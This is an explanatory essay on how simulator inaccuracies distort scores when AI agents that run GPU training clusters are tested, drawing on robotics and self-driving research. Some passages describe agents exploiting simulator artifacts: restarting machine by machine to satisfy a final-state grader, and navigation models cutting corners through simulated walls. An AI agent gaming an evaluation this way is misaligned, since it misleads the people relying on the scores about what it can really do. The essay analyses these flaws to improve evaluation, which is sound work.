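# What sim-to-real gaps in robotics and self-driving tests imply for evaluating AI agents on simulated GPU clusters

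## Simulated clusters, simulated robots and the reality gap

A simulator is a program that computes how a real system would respond to actions. Roboticists have used simulators since the early 1990s to design and test machines that would be slow, costly or dangerous to try out physically, and developers of self-driving cars later did the same. Both groups learned that a controller that works in simulation may fail on the hardware. Some people now propose to let AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools over many steps, run the large computer clusters on which companies train AI models. Testing an agent on such a cluster ties up hundreds of expensive chips, so a cheap substitute is attractive, but an agent that works on the substitute may likewise fail on the real cluster. The term "simulated cluster" covers any such substitute, from a purely computed model to a small live system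 with staged faults.

### What a training cluster is and what an agent would do on one

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that performs many calculations in parallel, and training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of them at once. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, a company that makes cluster-management software, describes in detail a cluster of 504 GPUs spread across 63 machines, with eight in each. Sixty machines did the training and three were spares. Very fast links join the GPUs inside a machine, a network joins the machines, and a separate network connects them to shared storage.

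In each training step, every GPU processes its own share of the data, and then the GPUs combine their results before the next step begins. The slowest GPU therefore sets the pace for the whole job, and one failed GPU can stop it. The job regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, to storage. On Lablup's cluster, checkpoints were typically about 2.2 hours apart during the main phase of training. After a failure, the operators restart from the latest checkpoint and lose any progress made since.

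Some faults stop a component and usually leave an error code, while fail-slow faults only reduce its speed and may leave no error. Lablup's operators had no record of how fast each training step ran, so they noticed slow machines only by comparing training sessions. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4,096-GPU job at Tencent that lost about 23,758 GPU-hours, 7% of its computing time, to such slowdowns.

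An agent in charge of a cluster would first have to find out why a job hangs. This is hard because when one GPU fails to join an exchange, all the others are left waiting and they all show the same symptom. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that works backwards. It graphs which exchange is waiting on which, goes to the exchange at the end of the chain, and then graphs the GPUs inside that exchange to find the ones holding up the rest. Somebody also has to decide how long a pause must last to count as a hang. The diagnostic system for stalled and slow jobs in *CCL-D* (2026) uses a threshold of five minutes.

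The agent would then take the suspect machine out of service. *Guard* (2026) describes a typical procedure of increasingly invasive recovery steps, with a health check after each. The machine then either returns to further validation or is replaced. Removing a healthy machine by mistake uses up a spare, while returning a faulty one to service brings the failure back.

The restart comes last and takes longer than it may appear to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) breaks down a coordinated restart in which restoring the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the first completed training step, and the rest came after the restore. An agent that reported success as soon as the checkpoint loaded would do so far too early.

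### Why real tests are expensive and hard to repeat

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an hour on one H100, an Nvidia GPU common in training clusters, cost $2.74 by an index of actual transactions and $3.53 by the median advertised rate. At those prices, 512 GPUs cost about $1,400 to $1,800 an hour. When Lablup's operators recovered a job by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours. An incident of that length would cost roughly $4,600 to $6,000 in machine time, and a test with a hundred such incidents would cost around half a million dollars for each agent. The true figure could well be lower, because some of Lablup's long outages happened on nights and weekends when nobody could respond, and an agent would presumably avoid that delay.

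The other difficulty is repeating experiments. Fail-slow faults come and go, and Zhou and colleagues describe them as random and hard to reproduce. Recovery times also vary from run to run. Salpekar and colleagues wanted to repeat their largest recovery measurements to filter out this noise, but the experiments used too many resources even for Meta.

A company that owns the machines can run real tests at a moderate scale. To check its diagnostic tool, the Meta team caused about 1,500 failures across dozens of jobs, each on hundreds of GPUs, over multiple days. The tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. All of these failures made the jobs hang, so the figure does not cover jobs that slow down but keep running.

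### The main stand-ins

Most people who want to test an agent have no such fleet and use something cheaper. The options fall roughly into these groups:

- Recorded telemetry, meaning logs and measurements saved from an incident. The agent reads them and names a cause, but it cannot act on anything.
- A computed model of the cluster. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026), in *AIReSim*, built a discrete-event simulator, a program that jumps from one event to the next (a failure, a repair, a restart) without running any training.
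- Emulated hardware, where real software runs on top of imitated devices. *Phantora* (2025) runs real training frameworks on a single GPU and simulates the GPU and network operations of a cluster. The system in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026) executes a chosen part of a large job on as few as two machines and replays the rest.
- A small live system with fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose to see how the system or its operator responds. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters*, do this with two GPUs. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, do it with live cloud software and 90 prepared problems.

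*SRE-Marathon* (2026) similarly divides benchmarks for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping computer services running. Some use frozen telemetry, some use fixed incidents behind mocked tools or recorded windows, and some use live clusters with one fault at a time.

A simulated cluster can't test an agent on what it leaves out. AIReSim takes as an input the probability that a failure is diagnosed correctly. It can therefore help to decide how many spare machines to keep or when to retire one that fails repeatedly, but it contains nothing for an agent to diagnose. *Cnuas* (2026) describes an emulator that runs the real driver and application on imitation devices, which should make it good for checking whether an agent issues valid commands. However, its timings are estimates that nobody has yet validated against physical machines, so it may not reproduce a slow link accurately.

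A small live system has real hardware and real logs, but its size limits what it can test. Cui and colleagues produced 220 labelled runs on two GPUs, including 60 in which one GPU waited for a fixed delay before every exchange. An agent looking for the slow GPU would have only two to choose from. Some faults also appear only at larger scale, so an agent that practises on a few machines will not encounter them. Tests on two to four of Lablup's machines went smoothly, but when 60 machines started together, loading the training data took more than eight hours. Each machine's storage traffic looked normal, but their combined small, scattered reads overloaded the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. After fixes to both the application and the storage, startup took less than eight minutes.

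### One incident, real and simulated

A training job is running on 512 GPUs in 64 machines when one network link degrades. No process crashes, but every step has to wait for traffic over that link, and the job stalls. The agent must find the machine with the bad link, remove it and resume training.

Zhou and colleagues report a real case close to this one, in which a job was training an audio model on about 500 GPUs. Each step took longer than it should have, but the time was steady, so automatic checks on step times and on the main phases of each step raised no alarm. A finer check compared how long the same communication operation took on different GPUs and showed that one group was far slower than another. Operations also took a long time in healthy groups, because they were waiting for the slow one. A targeted network test then found two machines with faults in the internal links that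 connect devices to the rest of the machine.

A simulated version of the 512-GPU incident could well be much easier than the real one. It might have clean telemetry, exactly one fault and restarts without penalty. With clean telemetry, the error counter on one link might jump while every other reading stays flat. Real alerts can be misleading. In another Tencent case, a job on about 10,000 GPUs, the monitoring system reported a "server port down" on an affected machine, and the operators scheduled a network repair. The cause was slow computation, and replacing the affected machines fixed the problem.

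Much of this research deliberately tests one fault at a time. *Beyond Microservices* (2026), which tests diagnostic tools on a service running a language model, does this to tie each symptom to a known cause, but acknowledges that real faults may coincide. On 23 October 2025, for example, two of Lablup's machines failed independently during the same outage.

Instant restarts are probably the most damaging simplification in a simulator, because they let an agent succeed without any diagnostic skill. The agent can remove one machine, restart, put the machine back if the job still stalls, and try the next. With 64 machines, it will reach the right one after about 32 attempts on average. If the grader (the rule, program or model that decides whether an agent succeeded) checks only the final state, this counts as a solved incident. On Lablup's cluster, loading after a restart took 33 minutes on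 average, so 32 attempts would mean more than 17 hours of loading alone. Many of the attempts would also fail before training began, since only 13 of the 104 sessions that Lablup's operators started by hand got that far.

Simplification can also make a task harder than the real one. Cui and colleagues gave a language model logs that a standard parser had condensed into templates. The model missed every out-of-memory failure in the test, but caught nearly all of them when given the raw logs. The diagnosis depended on knowing which GPU each message came from, and the parser had removed that information.

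### What robotics calls the gap

Evolutionary robotics ran into this problem early. Researchers let a program generate many robot controllers, discard the worst, and mutate and recombine the best over many generations. This takes far more trials than is practical on a physical robot, so they ran most of them in simulation. In the early 1990s, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada in Lausanne and a group at the University of Sussex evolved controllers for real robots, while the virtual creatures that Karl Sims and Jeffrey Ventrella evolved existed only in simulation. Around 2000, Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack at Brandeis University built evolved robots with a 3D printer.

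Today's robot simulators run on GPUs and can simulate thousands of robots at once. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results, which include drone controllers that outraced human champions with the help of simulated training. Developers of self-driving cars also use simulated traffic, partly to rehearse situations too rare or dangerous to stage on a road.

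The survey distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which people often confuse. The reality gap consists of the differences between a simulator and the real system it represents, such as a missing source of friction or, on a cluster, a restart that takes no time. The performance gap is the difference between an agent's scores in the simulator and in reality. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, because an agent may be robust to the differences or may not depend on the parts the simulator models incorrectly.

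A third term, predictivity, is how well the differences between agents in simulation match the differences between them in reality. For example, agent A might resolve 90% of simulated incidents and 60% of matching real ones, while agent B resolves 80% and 50%. Both performance gaps are 30 points, which is bad, but the simulation still ranks the agents correctly and shows the right difference between their scores. If B instead resolved 75% of the real incidents, its performance gap would shrink to five points, but the simulation would rank A above B even though B does better in reality.

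How much the reality gap matters depends on what the simulator is for. Someone who uses it to train an agent can tolerate badly wrong scores, provided that the agent gets better at the real task. Someone who uses it to rank agents needs predictivity but can tolerate scores that are uniformly too high. Certifying an agent, which means concluding from simulated results that it is good enough to put in charge of a real cluster, requires scores that are about right in absolute terms and simulated incidents that include the rare ones that would do the most harm. A simulator's success at one of these uses is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. The racing drones show that simulated practice can produce real skill, but not that anyone could judge from a simulated score whether a given drone is safe to fly.

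A good simulated score can also mislead in two ways. The agent may have learned a real skill that fails to transfer. For example, it might be expert at reading link error counters and then meet a cluster where the counters are missing or wrong. Or the score may come from a simulator artifact, a feature of the simulator or its scoring that the real system lacks. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that robot controllers can do very well in simulation simply by "abusing modeling inaccuracies", and the agent that restarts its way through 64 machines is doing the same thing, intentionally or not. Both agents would do badly on the real cluster, so a low real score wouldn't be enough to tell the two problems apart, but they need different remedies. Practice on more varied telemetry might help the agent that reads counters, while the one that restarts everything would keep its high score until someone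 changed the simulator to penalize restarts.

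## How an inaccurate simulator distorts a score

Roboticists define the reality gap and the performance gap mathematically. These definitions help explain why a nearly correct simulator can produce a badly wrong score and why a crude one sometimes ranks agents well.

### The two gaps in symbols

Both definitions treat the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, which on a cluster would cover every machine, link and process. The agent cannot see s directly and instead gets an observation, such as a log or the output of a command. It then takes an action a and earns a reward R(s, a), and the system moves to a new state. The distribution T(· | s, a) gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s, and O(· | s) gives the probability of each observation in state s.

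A simulator has its own versions of these rules, T_sim and O_sim, which differ from the real ones, T_real and O_real. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the reality gap mainly into a dynamics gap and a perception gap:

G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and E is an average over the states and actions that occur in the real system.

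Let D be the total variation distance, the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. Suppose a restart always works in the simulator but works only 13 times in 104 on the real cluster, the same success rate as the sessions that Lablup's operators started by hand. D for a restart is then 0.875, out of a maximum of 1. But if only one action in 20 is a restart and the simulator gets everything else right, the average, G_dyn, is only about 0.04, even if the restart decides how the incident ends.

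The performance gap compares results. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has seen so far. Its expected return in an environment M is

J_M(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ]

The sum runs over the steps t of an episode, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is one point for solving the incident and γ is 1, J is the success rate. The performance gap is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the real result from the simulated one and keeps the sign. That seems better for testing because the sign shows whether the simulator overrates or underrates the agent, and overrating is usually worse.

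The performance gap depends on π, so a simulated cluster does not have one performance gap. It has a different one for each agent.

### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) adds an "objective gap", which arises when success in the simulator is not real success. The last column of this table lists what each source might look like on a cluster, based on analogy rather than measurement.

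| Source | In robotics | Possible cluster counterpart (analogy) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Simulated parts are perfectly rigid and never wear out or overheat | Contention: other jobs compete for the same network and storage |
| Sensing | Simulated noise is simple and constant, while real noise changes with the situation | Metrics arrive late or go missing |
| Actuation | Simulated motors respond at once, while real ones lag and have hidden limits | A command times out, or takes effect on only some machines |
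| System design | Simulators leave out communication delays and safety mechanisms | The agent lacks permission to remove a machine, or has to wait for approval |
| Objective | A part reaches the right depth and counts as inserted, but would not hold in a real fixture | The grader accepts a cleared alert although the job is still stalled |

Sensing is hard to simulate realistically. Many robot simulators add random noise of a fixed size to every reading, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies trained this way may fail when real noise depends on the state of the system. A cluster simulator that drops 5% of all metrics at random could have the same weakness, because on a real cluster the metrics most likely to disappear may well be those from the failing machine.

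System design also includes how the test works. Simulated robots often start from positions that nobody could set up physically, and their rewards may depend on information that no real sensor provides. A cluster simulator would have a similar gap if it restored a clean state after every failed attempt, because a real cluster keeps the effects of half-finished commands.

The closest published support for these analogies comes from Liu and colleagues, who apply the same kind of analysis to language-model agents that use tools. Their examples include tool calls that time out, interfaces that return incomplete data, and agents that ignore delay and cost because the benchmark rewards only correct answers. The paper is mostly a research agenda, and its reported results concern language. GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when requests came in Chinese rather than English.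 Models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the interface expected English. A GPU cluster is a very different setting, but an agent there could presumably also make the right diagnosis and then issue a command that the real scheduler rejects.

Each source needs a different fix, so developers have to identify which one is causing the gap. *Physical AI* recommends replaying identical commands in the simulator and on the hardware to expose a dynamics gap, comparing sensor readings in matched states to expose a sensing gap, and checking the success rule against physical outcomes to expose an objective gap. In its example, robots at one site stall while opening drawers. The simulated robot approaches and grips the handle the same way but opens the drawer easily, so the error is probably in the simulated drawer. That drawer turns out to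 lack a soft-close damper.

Calibration could not have fixed that simulator, because it did not model a damper. Similarly, a cluster model without shared storage could not reproduce the eight-hour startup on Lablup's cluster, whatever failure rates it used.

### How small errors compound

Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, a simulator has at most a 1% probability of responding differently from the real cluster. If the same agent runs on both and makes the same random choices, it takes the same actions in both until the responses first differ. The probability that the two runs have diverged after n steps is therefore at most 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 26% for a 30-step episode and about 87% for a 200-step episode.

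If the grader applies the same rule to both runs, their results can differ only in episodes that diverged. An agent that solves 90% of the simulated 30-step incidents must therefore solve at least 64% of the real ones. With 200 steps, that guaranteed minimum drops to about 3%. To keep the difference within five points over 200 steps, the simulator could respond wrongly at most once in about 3,900 steps.

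*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides a simulator's error at each step into two parts. Response error is what the simulator would get wrong even if it were in the same situation as the real system. State-displacement error arises because the simulator has already moved to a different situation. Suppose the simulator releases a suspect machine at once, while the real scheduler takes ten minutes. The missing delay is a response error. Five minutes later, the simulated job is already restarting while the real agent is still waiting, and any differences that result are state-displacement error. Only state-displacement error builds up from step to step.

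Developers who start a simulator from recorded real states and compare one step at a time measure only the response error. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a longer check, offline replay, in which the simulator runs through a full recorded sequence of real actions and developers average the squared distance between simulated and real states. This does capture displacement, but only for the actions in the recording.

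### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma is a standard result in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Under the lemma, a policy earns nearly the same return in a model as in reality if every reward and transition probability in the model is close enough to its true value. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved this for agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it.

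The original lemma sets a very strict standard for "close enough". To keep the error in the return below ε, each value must be accurate to within the order of (ε / (N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest possible return. A cluster of 64 machines, each either healthy or faulty, has 2⁶⁴ states. For a 30-step incident worth one point and a tolerance of 0.05, every probability would have to be right to about 10⁻⁴⁴. The lemma was sufficient for Kearns and Singh to show that the experience an agent needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which did not require a practical accuracy target.

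Modern versions do without the number of states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V and V̂ are the values of the same policy in the two environments. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward. ε_T is the largest error in the transitions, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities. Moving 1% of the probability to the wrong state lowers one probability by 0.01 and raises another by 0.01, so the 1% in the example above corresponds to ε_T = 0.02. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that still matter.

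The transition error is multiplied by the square of this horizon, and the reward error only by the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less severe. They are probably more serious than that suggests in a test with a pass-or-fail grader. If the grader accepts a cleared alert while the job is stalled, the reward is wrong by a whole point at the only step that gives one.

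Lobel and Parr show that the usual bound is also loose, because its proof adds the full transition error at every step, even after the errors already counted account for all of the probability. They instead track the overlap between the two distributions, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. With ε_T = 0.02, this is the 0.99ᵗ from above.

The difference is large for long tasks. Suppose a job earns one point for each of H steps in which it makes progress, and the simulator gets the rewards right. The older bound on the error is ε_T·H(H − 1)/4, while Lobel and Parr's is H − (2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)ᴴ). With ε_T = 0.02 they give:

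| Steps, and most points possible | Older bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 200 | 199 points | 113 points |
| 400 | 798 points | 302 points |

At 400 steps, the older bound allows an error of twice the maximum score, so it is useless. The newer bound is the tightest possible under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct two environments whose scores differ by the full amount it allows. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward at every step, while in the other it has a small chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit.

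Most divergences on a cluster should be milder than that. A different timestamp in a log changes nothing, and an agent that meets an unexpected timeout can check what happened and try again. Errors that make an incident harder also partly cancel those that make it easier. The 26% for a 30-step episode is therefore an upper bound, and the actual performance gap could be far smaller.

How much smaller depends on whether the agent can recover. *Physical AI* cites a related result on robots that learn by copying an expert. If a robot makes mistakes with probability ε in the situations that the expert visited, its shortfall relative to the expert over T steps can grow as T²ε, because each mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and more mistakes. If the training also covers the situations that the robot gets into, the shortfall grows roughly as uTε, where u is an upper bound on the damage from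 a single wrong action. This result concerns the robot's errors, but u should matter in a similar way for the simulator's errors. On a cluster, u is small for a mistaken query and very large for deleting the only good checkpoint.

The ceiling also depends on the error being at most 1% in every situation. If the simulator makes restarts free and instant, the error far exceeds 1% each time the agent restarts. These errors always favour the agent, so they do not cancel.

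Developers can rarely verify such an assumption everywhere, since they only have data on what people have already done. The survey of model-based methods gives a second version of the lemma for this case. Its bound has one term for the model's error on the data and another for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected it. A simulator fitted to human operators' logs could therefore be accurate for agents that act like those operators but quite wrong for an agent that tries something they never did.

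### Why the winner's score is too high

So far the agent was fixed in advance. In practice, people test many agents, or many versions of one agent, and keep the one with the highest score. This adds another error, because it favors agents whose scores the simulator happens to inflate most.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. They consider a controller with adjustable settings θ and a simulator with uncertain physical parameters ξ, such as masses and time delays. J(θ, ξ) is the controller's expected return under those parameters, and Ĵ_n(θ) is its average return over n simulators with randomly drawn parameters. The bias is

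E[ max Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

where each maximum is over θ. The first term is the average score of whichever settings win in simulation. The second is the best average performance that any settings can really achieve. The difference is never negative, even if the errors in the simulator's parameters average out to zero, because the maximum picks out the favourable errors. It shrinks on average as n grows.

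The paper illustrates this bias with a person in a catapult who does not know whether they are on Mars or Venus and wants to set the spring to keep the expected flight as low as possible. Optimizing the spring over 30 simulated draws of the planet produced a bias of about 0.9 metres of extra height.

The same thing happens with a leaderboard. Suppose 20 agents would each solve exactly 50% of real incidents, and the simulator misjudges each agent's success rate by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the winner will score about 69% on average, even though its real success rate is 50%. The winner's average score would be about 62% with five agents and about 75% with a hundred.

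Running more simulated incidents doesn't correct the simulator's errors, because it reduces only the random error from which incidents were sampled. If the simulator returns unusually clean link counters, an agent that relies on them will score too high however many incidents are run. An error that raises every agent's score by the same amount doesn't affect which agent is selected, but it does add to the winner's inflated score. Agents built on the same underlying model probably share much of their error too, in which case the true bias would be smaller than the 19 points in the example.

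Selection is still worthwhile if the agents really differ. Suppose their true success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%. On average, the winner of 20 will then score about 76% in the simulator and achieve about 63% on the real cluster. That is much better than the 50% expected from a random agent, but about 13 points below the simulated score.

Muratore and colleagues also tested controllers on two physical devices, a tilting plate that has to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Controllers trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the hardware they failed in all but two trials with the plate and in every trial with the pole. This fits the theory but does not isolate the bias, since a controller could also fail because of ordinary modelling errors that it never took advantage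 of. (Controllers that exploit specific flaws are the subject of a later section.)

Every choice based on simulated scores is a selection of this kind, including the choice of a prompt, a set of tools or a training checkpoint. *Physical AI* therefore warns that trials used to select a policy cannot certify it. Retesting on new simulated incidents would remove the effect of chance in the original set, but not the simulator's error. Measuring that error requires runs on a real cluster.

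### Inaccurate but useful, accurate but misleading

A simulator ranks two agents correctly as long as its errors for them differ by less than their real success rates do. With independent errors of 10 points per agent, as above, the simulator will misorder two agents about 2% of the time if their real success rates are 30 points apart, 24% of the time if they are 10 points apart, and 36% if they are five points apart.

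The correlation between simulated and real scores therefore depends on how much the agents' real success rates vary. With the same 10-point errors, the correlation would be about 0.89 if those rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, and about 0.29 if they had a standard deviation of 3. A simulator that easily separates good agents from bad ones may be almost useless for choosing among the best few. The correlations that roboticists have measured in paired tests also depend on the spread of the group tested.

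Accuracy also matters more in some situations than in others. Aljalbout and colleagues report that models trained to be accurate near high-reward situations produced better control than models trained to be equally accurate everywhere. *Physical AI* suggests asking whether a simulator reproduces the events that change the correct action, such as a grasp that slips or a peg that jams. On a cluster, the correct action rarely depends on the exact temperature of a healthy GPU, but it does depend on whether a link or a GPU is slow.

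*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) quotes a 1997 hypothesis by the roboticist Jakobi that controllers which are reliably fit in simulation will transfer to reality, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. The word "reliably" is important because the hypothesis concerned simulators with a lot of added noise, in which a controller could not consistently do well by relying on an inaccurate detail.

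The opposite problem is a simulator that is accurate about everything it contains but omits cases that matter. *Physical AI* calls this a distribution gap. Suppose a simulated cluster perfectly reproduces single-fault incidents and contains only those, but one in ten real incidents involves two faults at once. Agent A solves 90% of single-fault incidents and 20% of double-fault ones. Agent B solves 86% and 80%. A scores higher in the simulator, 90% to 86%, but on the real cluster A solves 83% of all incidents and B about 85%. If double faults also cause the longest outages, B's advantage is much larger than two points. Checking the simulator's accuracy on single-fault incidents would not reveal the problem.

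In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real tests of self-driving cars. They caution that reducing a discrepancy between simulation and reality does not by itself make the test verdicts agree. Only 61 of the studies reported metrics from more than one of four families (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). In the others, it is hard to tell whether more realistic camera images, for example, came with more realistic driving.

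Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong test result. A simulator that is harsher than reality in some respect produces false alarms, and engineers waste time on failures that never happen on the road. One that is too benign produces false confidence because it misses failures that do happen. On a cluster, somebody would probably discover a false alarm fairly soon, when they tried to reproduce the failure on real machines. False confidence could last until the agent meets a real incident of the kind that the simulator left out, because nobody would have a reason to look for the problem sooner.

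## Paired tests of robots in simulation and reality

Roboticists use paired tests to measure how far they can trust a simulator. In these tests, the same system attempts matched tasks in the simulator and in reality. The correlation between simulated and real scores has ranged from −0.48 to 0.99, depending on the simulator, the tasks and the robots.

### Two measures of predictivity

Suppose that each of n agents has a simulated score sᵢ and a real score rᵢ. The sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

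SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages. An SRCC of 1 means real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking errors are:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| · 1[ (sᵢ < sⱼ) ≠ (rᵢ < rⱼ) ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the simulator puts agents i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each agent, the formula finds the largest real difference between it and any agent the simulator misorders with it, then averages these differences over all agents. The ideal value is 0.

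Four imaginary cluster agents show how the measures work:

| Agent | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 75% | 55% |
| D | 60% | 20% |

The SRCC is 0.92. The simulator puts only B and C in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 5 points, so each contributes 0.05 and the MMRV is 0.025. If the simulator swapped the scores of C and D, it would place the worst agent above one that is really 35 points better. The SRCC would fall to 0.14 and the MMRV would rise to 0.19.

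Neither measure reflects that this simulator overrates every agent by 20 to 40 points. If every agent failed every simulated incident, the scores would be useless, but the MMRV would improve from 0.19 to 0.14 because the formula counts a tie against only the weaker agent of each pair.

### The robot that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) introduced SRCC to test Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that a 2019 competition had used to compare navigation software. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three ways in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory and scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera, so the simulated robot faced the same room as the real one. The task was to reach a point at a given distance and direction and stop within 20 centimetres of it.

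The researchers tested nine neural-network models, one for each combination of three kinds of vision (a depth camera, a colour camera, and depth estimated from colour images) and three versions of the training simulator. Each model made each of five trips three times in every arrangement, which came to 405 runs in reality and 405 in simulation. The real runs took 40.5 hours under human supervision, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

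With the competition's settings, all but one of the models succeeded on nearly every simulated run. Their real success rates varied widely, and the SRCC for success was only 0.18. The SRCC was 0.603 for SPL (success weighted by path length), a score that is lower for roundabout routes, but simulated SPL still put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall, as characters do in many video games. Habitat then measured the step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall. The models learned to exploit this to cut corners. On the real robot, bump sensors forced a stop at the first contact. The published SPL scores show the effect: the competition settings overrated the three models trained with sliding by about 16 points on average, and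 the other six by about 8. (Sliding may not explain the whole difference, because those three models had also trained without any random errors in the robot's movements.)

Kadian and colleagues then searched for better simulator settings by computing the SRCC for each combination of sliding (on or off) and 11 levels of random movement error. The best combination had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the SRCC for success to 0.844 and for SPL to 0.875, and reduced the number of misordered pairs from 9 to 5. Real robots never move exactly as commanded, so the researchers suspect their model of movement errors did not fit this robot. Adding realistic-looking noise to a simulator does not necessarily make it more predictive.

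The tuning and the final measurement used the same nine models, the same rooms and the same real runs. Picking the best of 22 settings tends to inflate the result, as picking the best of many agents does, so the SRCC of 0.844 is probably somewhat too high. Most of the improvement is probably genuine, because the main change removed a known physical error. A cleaner test would have tuned the simulator on some of the models and rooms and reported the SRCC for the others.

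The remaining ranking errors were also less serious. The MMRV, calculated from the rounded SPL scores that were published, fell from about 0.11 to about 0.04. Before the change, the worst error involved two models that were 20 points apart in reality, and afterwards it involved two that were 9 points apart. Both versions of the simulator ranked the right model first, but the original did so by only one point.

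### Matching the simulator to the task

*What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations* (Silwal, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) compared five pre-trained vision components, which turn camera images into a form that a robot controller can use, to find out whether simulation shows which one works best on real robots. Scores on CortexBench, a general collection of simulated tasks, had an SRCC of −0.475 with real results. The team then built simulated versions of its real tasks, matched the number of training demonstrations, and used the last saved version of each controller, because picking the best version would have taken too many real trials. After these changes, the SRCC rose to 0.895.

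Each data point behind these two numbers combines one component with one of four tasks, so the 0.895 correlation is partly due to some tasks being easy both in simulation and on real robots. Subtracting each task's average from the published success rates reduces it to about 0.66, which better indicates how well the simulator compares components on a given task. The negative figure may likewise mostly reflect tasks that were easy in CortexBench but hard on the robots. CLIP had the lowest average both in CortexBench and on real hardware, so CortexBench did not rank the components backwards overall.

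This was also not a strict paired test, because the team trained separate controllers on simulated and real demonstrations for these four tasks. Most of the simulation-trained controllers failed on the real robots. At moving an arm to a target position, they succeeded 80% to 97% of the time in simulation and never in reality. The exception was a fifth task, finding a place in an apartment from a photograph, for which the team had trained controllers by large-scale trial and error in simulation. The best of these succeeded in nine of ten real trials, compared with 60% of the time in simulation. Simulation was a fairly good guide to which vision component to use, even for tasks where the controllers trained in simulation failed on the real robots.

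How accurate a simulator has to be, and in what respect, also depends on the task. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, reconstructed three tasks from phone scans and videos and then removed one feature at a time. They compared the results with IsaacLab, a general-purpose simulator in which they could not get the soft toy to work. The table gives the correlation with real success rates:

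| Simulator | Packing a soft toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reconstruction | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | – | 0.237 | 0.649 |

Getting the colours right mattered far more than fitting the physics for pushing a block, but the physics mattered more for packing a toy. The rope task also shows the weakness of MMRV. Nearly every controller failed at it in IsaacLab, and IsaacLab's correlation was much lower than that of the reconstruction without colour correction, yet IsaacLab had the better MMRV (0.270 against 0.343).

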